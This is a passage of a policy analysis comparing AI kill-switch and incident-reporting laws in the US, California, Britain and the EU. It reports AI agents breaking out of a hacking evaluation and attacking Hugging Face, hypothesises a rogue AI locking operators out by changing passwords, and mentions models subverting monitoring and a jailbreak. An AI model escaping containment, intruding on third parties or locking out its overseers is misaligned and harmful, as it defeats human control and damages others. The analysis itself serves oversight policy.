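The definition of loss of control has the same problem. The bill's examples, such as a system subverting its monitoring or gaining unauthorised access to its own weights, do not limit it. An agent that books a cheap flight because it has misunderstood a request for a fast one is also pursuing an unintended goal. DHS could set sensible limits in its rules, but the bill explicitly lets it update only the definitions of covered companies and technology, not of covered incidents. Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026)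 reports that CISA would also determine which incidents count, which goes further than the bill's text.

Information that companies submit would be exempt from federal, state and local freedom of information laws. The exemption would protect details that attackers could use, and companies may report more frankly if competitors cannot read their reports. But a deployer using the same model would not learn of a failed shutdown at another company. Congress could require DHS to publish a short summary of each incident, as the nuclear regulator does for reactor trips.

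### Whether the bill would have applied in June and July 2026

*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Ted Lieu's office, 2026) claims that the bill "addresses the problems caused by these two recent incidents" (the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 and the attack on Hugging Face). The bill's text makes this doubtful in both cases.

OpenAI's agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, when they broke out. The bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes* concludes that the bill therefore leaves out "the exact scenarios that prompted lawmakers to address this issue".

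One could reasonably argue that the exclusion does not apply. The bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and the environment was no longer controlled once the agents had reached the internet. Hugging Face was also not part of any test. But the bill does not define "other structured testing," which leaves room for a company's lawyers to read the exclusion broadly, as they would have every reason to do. OpenAI could say that the run was an evaluation from start to finish.

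Another difficulty is that one of the models was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so it was not earning $500 million from customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which Lieu's office names as the model that escaped, fits the definition better.

If a court found the incident covered, the reporting deadline would depend on when OpenAI became aware of it. If the alert of 27 June counted as awareness, the deadline would have been 12 July, when the agents were already inside Hugging Face's systems. If the company became aware only when it connected the two events on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face in either case, as Hugging Face was the victim and not a user of the models.

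SB 53's exclusion is narrower than the federal bill's. It exempts deception of the developer only in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, not deception. Copying that wording into the federal bill would keep routine tests out of the reports but include escapes. Adding a duty to warn outsiders whose systems an agent has entered would help even more.

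In June, Commerce used an export licence requirement. The bill's notice duty applies only to DHS orders, and nothing in the bill prevents Commerce from using export law again. It is also unclear whether DHS could have issued its own order. The dispute was about the jailbreak that Amazon researchers had found. A model that helps an attacker may be pursuing a goal its developer did not intend, but the researchers' work was probably structured testing.

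### Other bills in Congress

Three broader proposals were under discussion in early December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Power over models | Bearing on records and notices |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Government can block a dangerous model, but there are no binding federal safety standards | An earlier version provided for reports of potential catastrophic-risk incidents |
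| MONITOR Act | Developers need approval before they release an advanced model | A refusal before release interrupts no customer's work |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government can also require limits on how fast capabilities grow | Government evaluators inside companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |

The SAFE AI Act's evaluators could see decisions that never appear in an incident report, such as the advice of OpenAI's staff on 27 June to let the test continue. Its liability rule might also encourage companies to keep good logs, since a company that is sued needs evidence of what its agent did. But the rule could discourage a company from keeping logs it expects to be incriminating, so it would work better with a minimum retention period. Most of the draft's measures would not take effect for 18 months.

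Feldgoise and colleagues also link to two other federal kill switch proposals, Senate bill 5417 and one from Representative Kean. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill it has not passed by then, including the AI Kill Switch Act, lapses and must be reintroduced.

### California's recommendations of November 2026

California may act sooner. In September, Newsom signed California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents working together to defeat companies' security protocols. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

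The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises them. Companies would need verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a CalMatters article in Lost Coast Outpost, adds that the state would use this power if a company refused to contain a system itself. Developers of large systems would have to show that they could shut those systems down.

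The deadline for reporting critical safety incidents would fall from 15 days to 48 hours. This would greatly help an authority that may need to order a stop, because a report that arrives after two weeks can only help it understand what went wrong. Two days is still too slow for a customer whose agent has just stopped. The governor's summary does not mention notifying users or preserving logs, and preserving logs would matter most under a power meant for companies that refuse to cooperate.

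The panel also suggests that state officials could assign auditors, so that companies would not choose who examines their shutdown tests. A METR employee told a state Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies.

None of these proposals is law. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority". Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that he intends to move quickly after taking office in January.

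In the week of the recommendations, California's attorney general also sued OpenAI over the cyberattacks by its agents. Under general American law, a company that expects a lawsuit must keep the relevant evidence, and a court can order it to hand over its logs. These rules fill part of the gap left by AI laws, but only once a dispute is likely, so a company can still delete the logs of a halt that seemed harmless at the time.

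### The British Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

Britain has no law devoted to advanced AI. Supporters of a power to shut down AI systems have instead proposed an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025 to update the rules for essential services and their suppliers. In September, the TechRadar journalist Hale (2026) reported in *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* that the government had rejected calls for an AI kill switch. The title comes from one objection, that a British switch would not protect the country from systems built in the United States.

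That objection has some force against a power to stop models, since most of the companies that run the leading ones are American. It is much weaker against a duty to tell British customers when a model has stopped, because that duty could apply to any company selling in Britain, wherever its servers were.

The bill as introduced already requires something similar for computer incidents. Data centres, cloud companies and firms that manage other organisations' IT would have to identify and notify the British customers likely to be affected by a significant incident. They would also have to notify the regulator within 24 hours and send a full notification within 72. It is uncertain whether a deliberate halt would count as an incident, or whether a company that sells access to an AI model would count as a cloud company. An amendment settling those two points would be a smaller change than a kill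 switch and would help customers more.

Neither change looks likely soon. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles before a British AI bill.

### Arguments over government shutdown powers

In the statement from Lieu's office, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group that supports the American bill, points out that no law guarantees that the largest AI companies can stop their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network compares shutdown controls to brakes, which let people drive faster, and argues that customers will trust agents with more important work if somebody can reliably stop them. The statement also cites a poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. This is unsurprising, and it is little evidence of who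 voters think should control the shutdown.

The events of 2026 support the case for a tested ability to halt models. Anthropic could withdraw two models within hours, but OpenAI needed ten days from its first attempt on 19 July to find and stop every version of one model family. A company that had practised would probably have been faster.

*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) calls kill-switch proposals "dangerously unclear" about who would use the switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. CyberScoop's article argues that the AI Kill Switch Act gives CISA too much discretion, and that revenue and computing power are poor measures of how dangerous an agent is. Newsom made a similar argument about model size in 2024.

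The bill's supporters can answer that an order must be proportionate, that DHS must consult two other officials and report to Congress, and that the company can go to court. This is much more procedure than Anthropic had in June. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the government has enormous power over these models but no coherent legal framework for using it. Rejecting the bill would therefore leave the government able to shut models down under fewer rules. Even so, the critics are right about the definition of loss of control. Procedure after an order is a poor substitute for a clear statement of what justifies one, especially when the order stays in force during the appeal.

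The other main objection is that a kill switch gives attackers a new target. CyberScoop's article compares it to the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in access for the government. Researchers found a serious flaw in it the next year. The article says the comparison is imperfect because the Clipper Chip threatened the secrecy of messages, while a kill switch threatens the availability of services. It warns of banks, power grids and water systems coming to depend on agents that somebody can force offline.

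The comparison with the Clipper Chip is weaker than that concession suggests. The chip gave the government a way to decrypt communications, while the bill leaves the switch with the company, which would act on a written order. AI companies can already cut off their customers, so much of the risk exists without the bill. The bill could add a new risk, because a forged emergency order could fool a company's staff, just as a copied display name fooled the agent in Perez's case. The bill does not specify how a company should verify an order or how users should verify a notice. Both kinds of verification would be easy to add, for example with digital signatures.

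*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion article by Bambauer and Nguyen in the Washington Examiner, considers a rogue AI that has changed its servers' passwords and locked out the people trying to stop it. A kill switch that relied on those passwords would be useless. This is a good reason to keep the shutdown mechanism on separate equipment with separate credentials, and to test it regularly.

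According to CyberScoop's article, the bill would reinforce European fears that Washington could switch off American technology at will. The June order has already shown that it can do so. A duty to notify every user, which the bill does not limit to Americans, would at least give a European hospital an explanation for a shutdown.

An order to stop an agent may also fail. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that if a company refused to act, neither federal nor state authorities could lawfully cut the electricity quickly. Officials might not know where the agent was running, and in two recent events, backup power kept data centres going after they lost their connection to the grid. Colgan and colleagues find that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

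Feldgoise and colleagues recommend looking for the least disruptive measure that will end the incident. Blocking one malicious customer's account affects nobody else, whereas disconnecting a data centre affects everyone who uses it. A narrower measure also leaves fewer people to notify. The AI Kill Switch Act does not require companies to keep a list of the services that depend on a model, though officials could use such a list to choose a measure more carefully and companies could use it to send notices.

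### The main regimes compared

The last two columns list duties that apply after an incident or a stop. "None" means the measure imposes no specific duty of that kind, though other laws may.

| Law or proposal | Trigger | Recipient | Deadline | Preserving logs | Telling users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | Safety incident | State attorney general | 72 hours | None | None |
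| California SB 53 (in force) | Critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority if lives are at imminent risk | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Critical safety incident | Office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | None | None |
| AI Kill Switch Act, incidents (bill) | Covered incident, including interference with a shutdown | DHS | 15 days | None | None |
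| AI Kill Switch Act, orders (bill) | Shutdown or other emergency order from DHS | DHS, and operators and users | As soon as practicable | Model weights and telemetry | Yes, where practicable |
| California recommendations (November 2026) | Critical safety incident | State government | 48 hours | Not in the governor's summary | Not in the governor's summary |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill (as introduced) | Significant computer incident | Regulator | 24 hours, then a full notification within 72 | None | Yes, for affected customers of data centres, cloud companies and IT managers |
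| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (mostly from December 2027) | Serious incident | National authority | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | At least six months | None for a halt alone |
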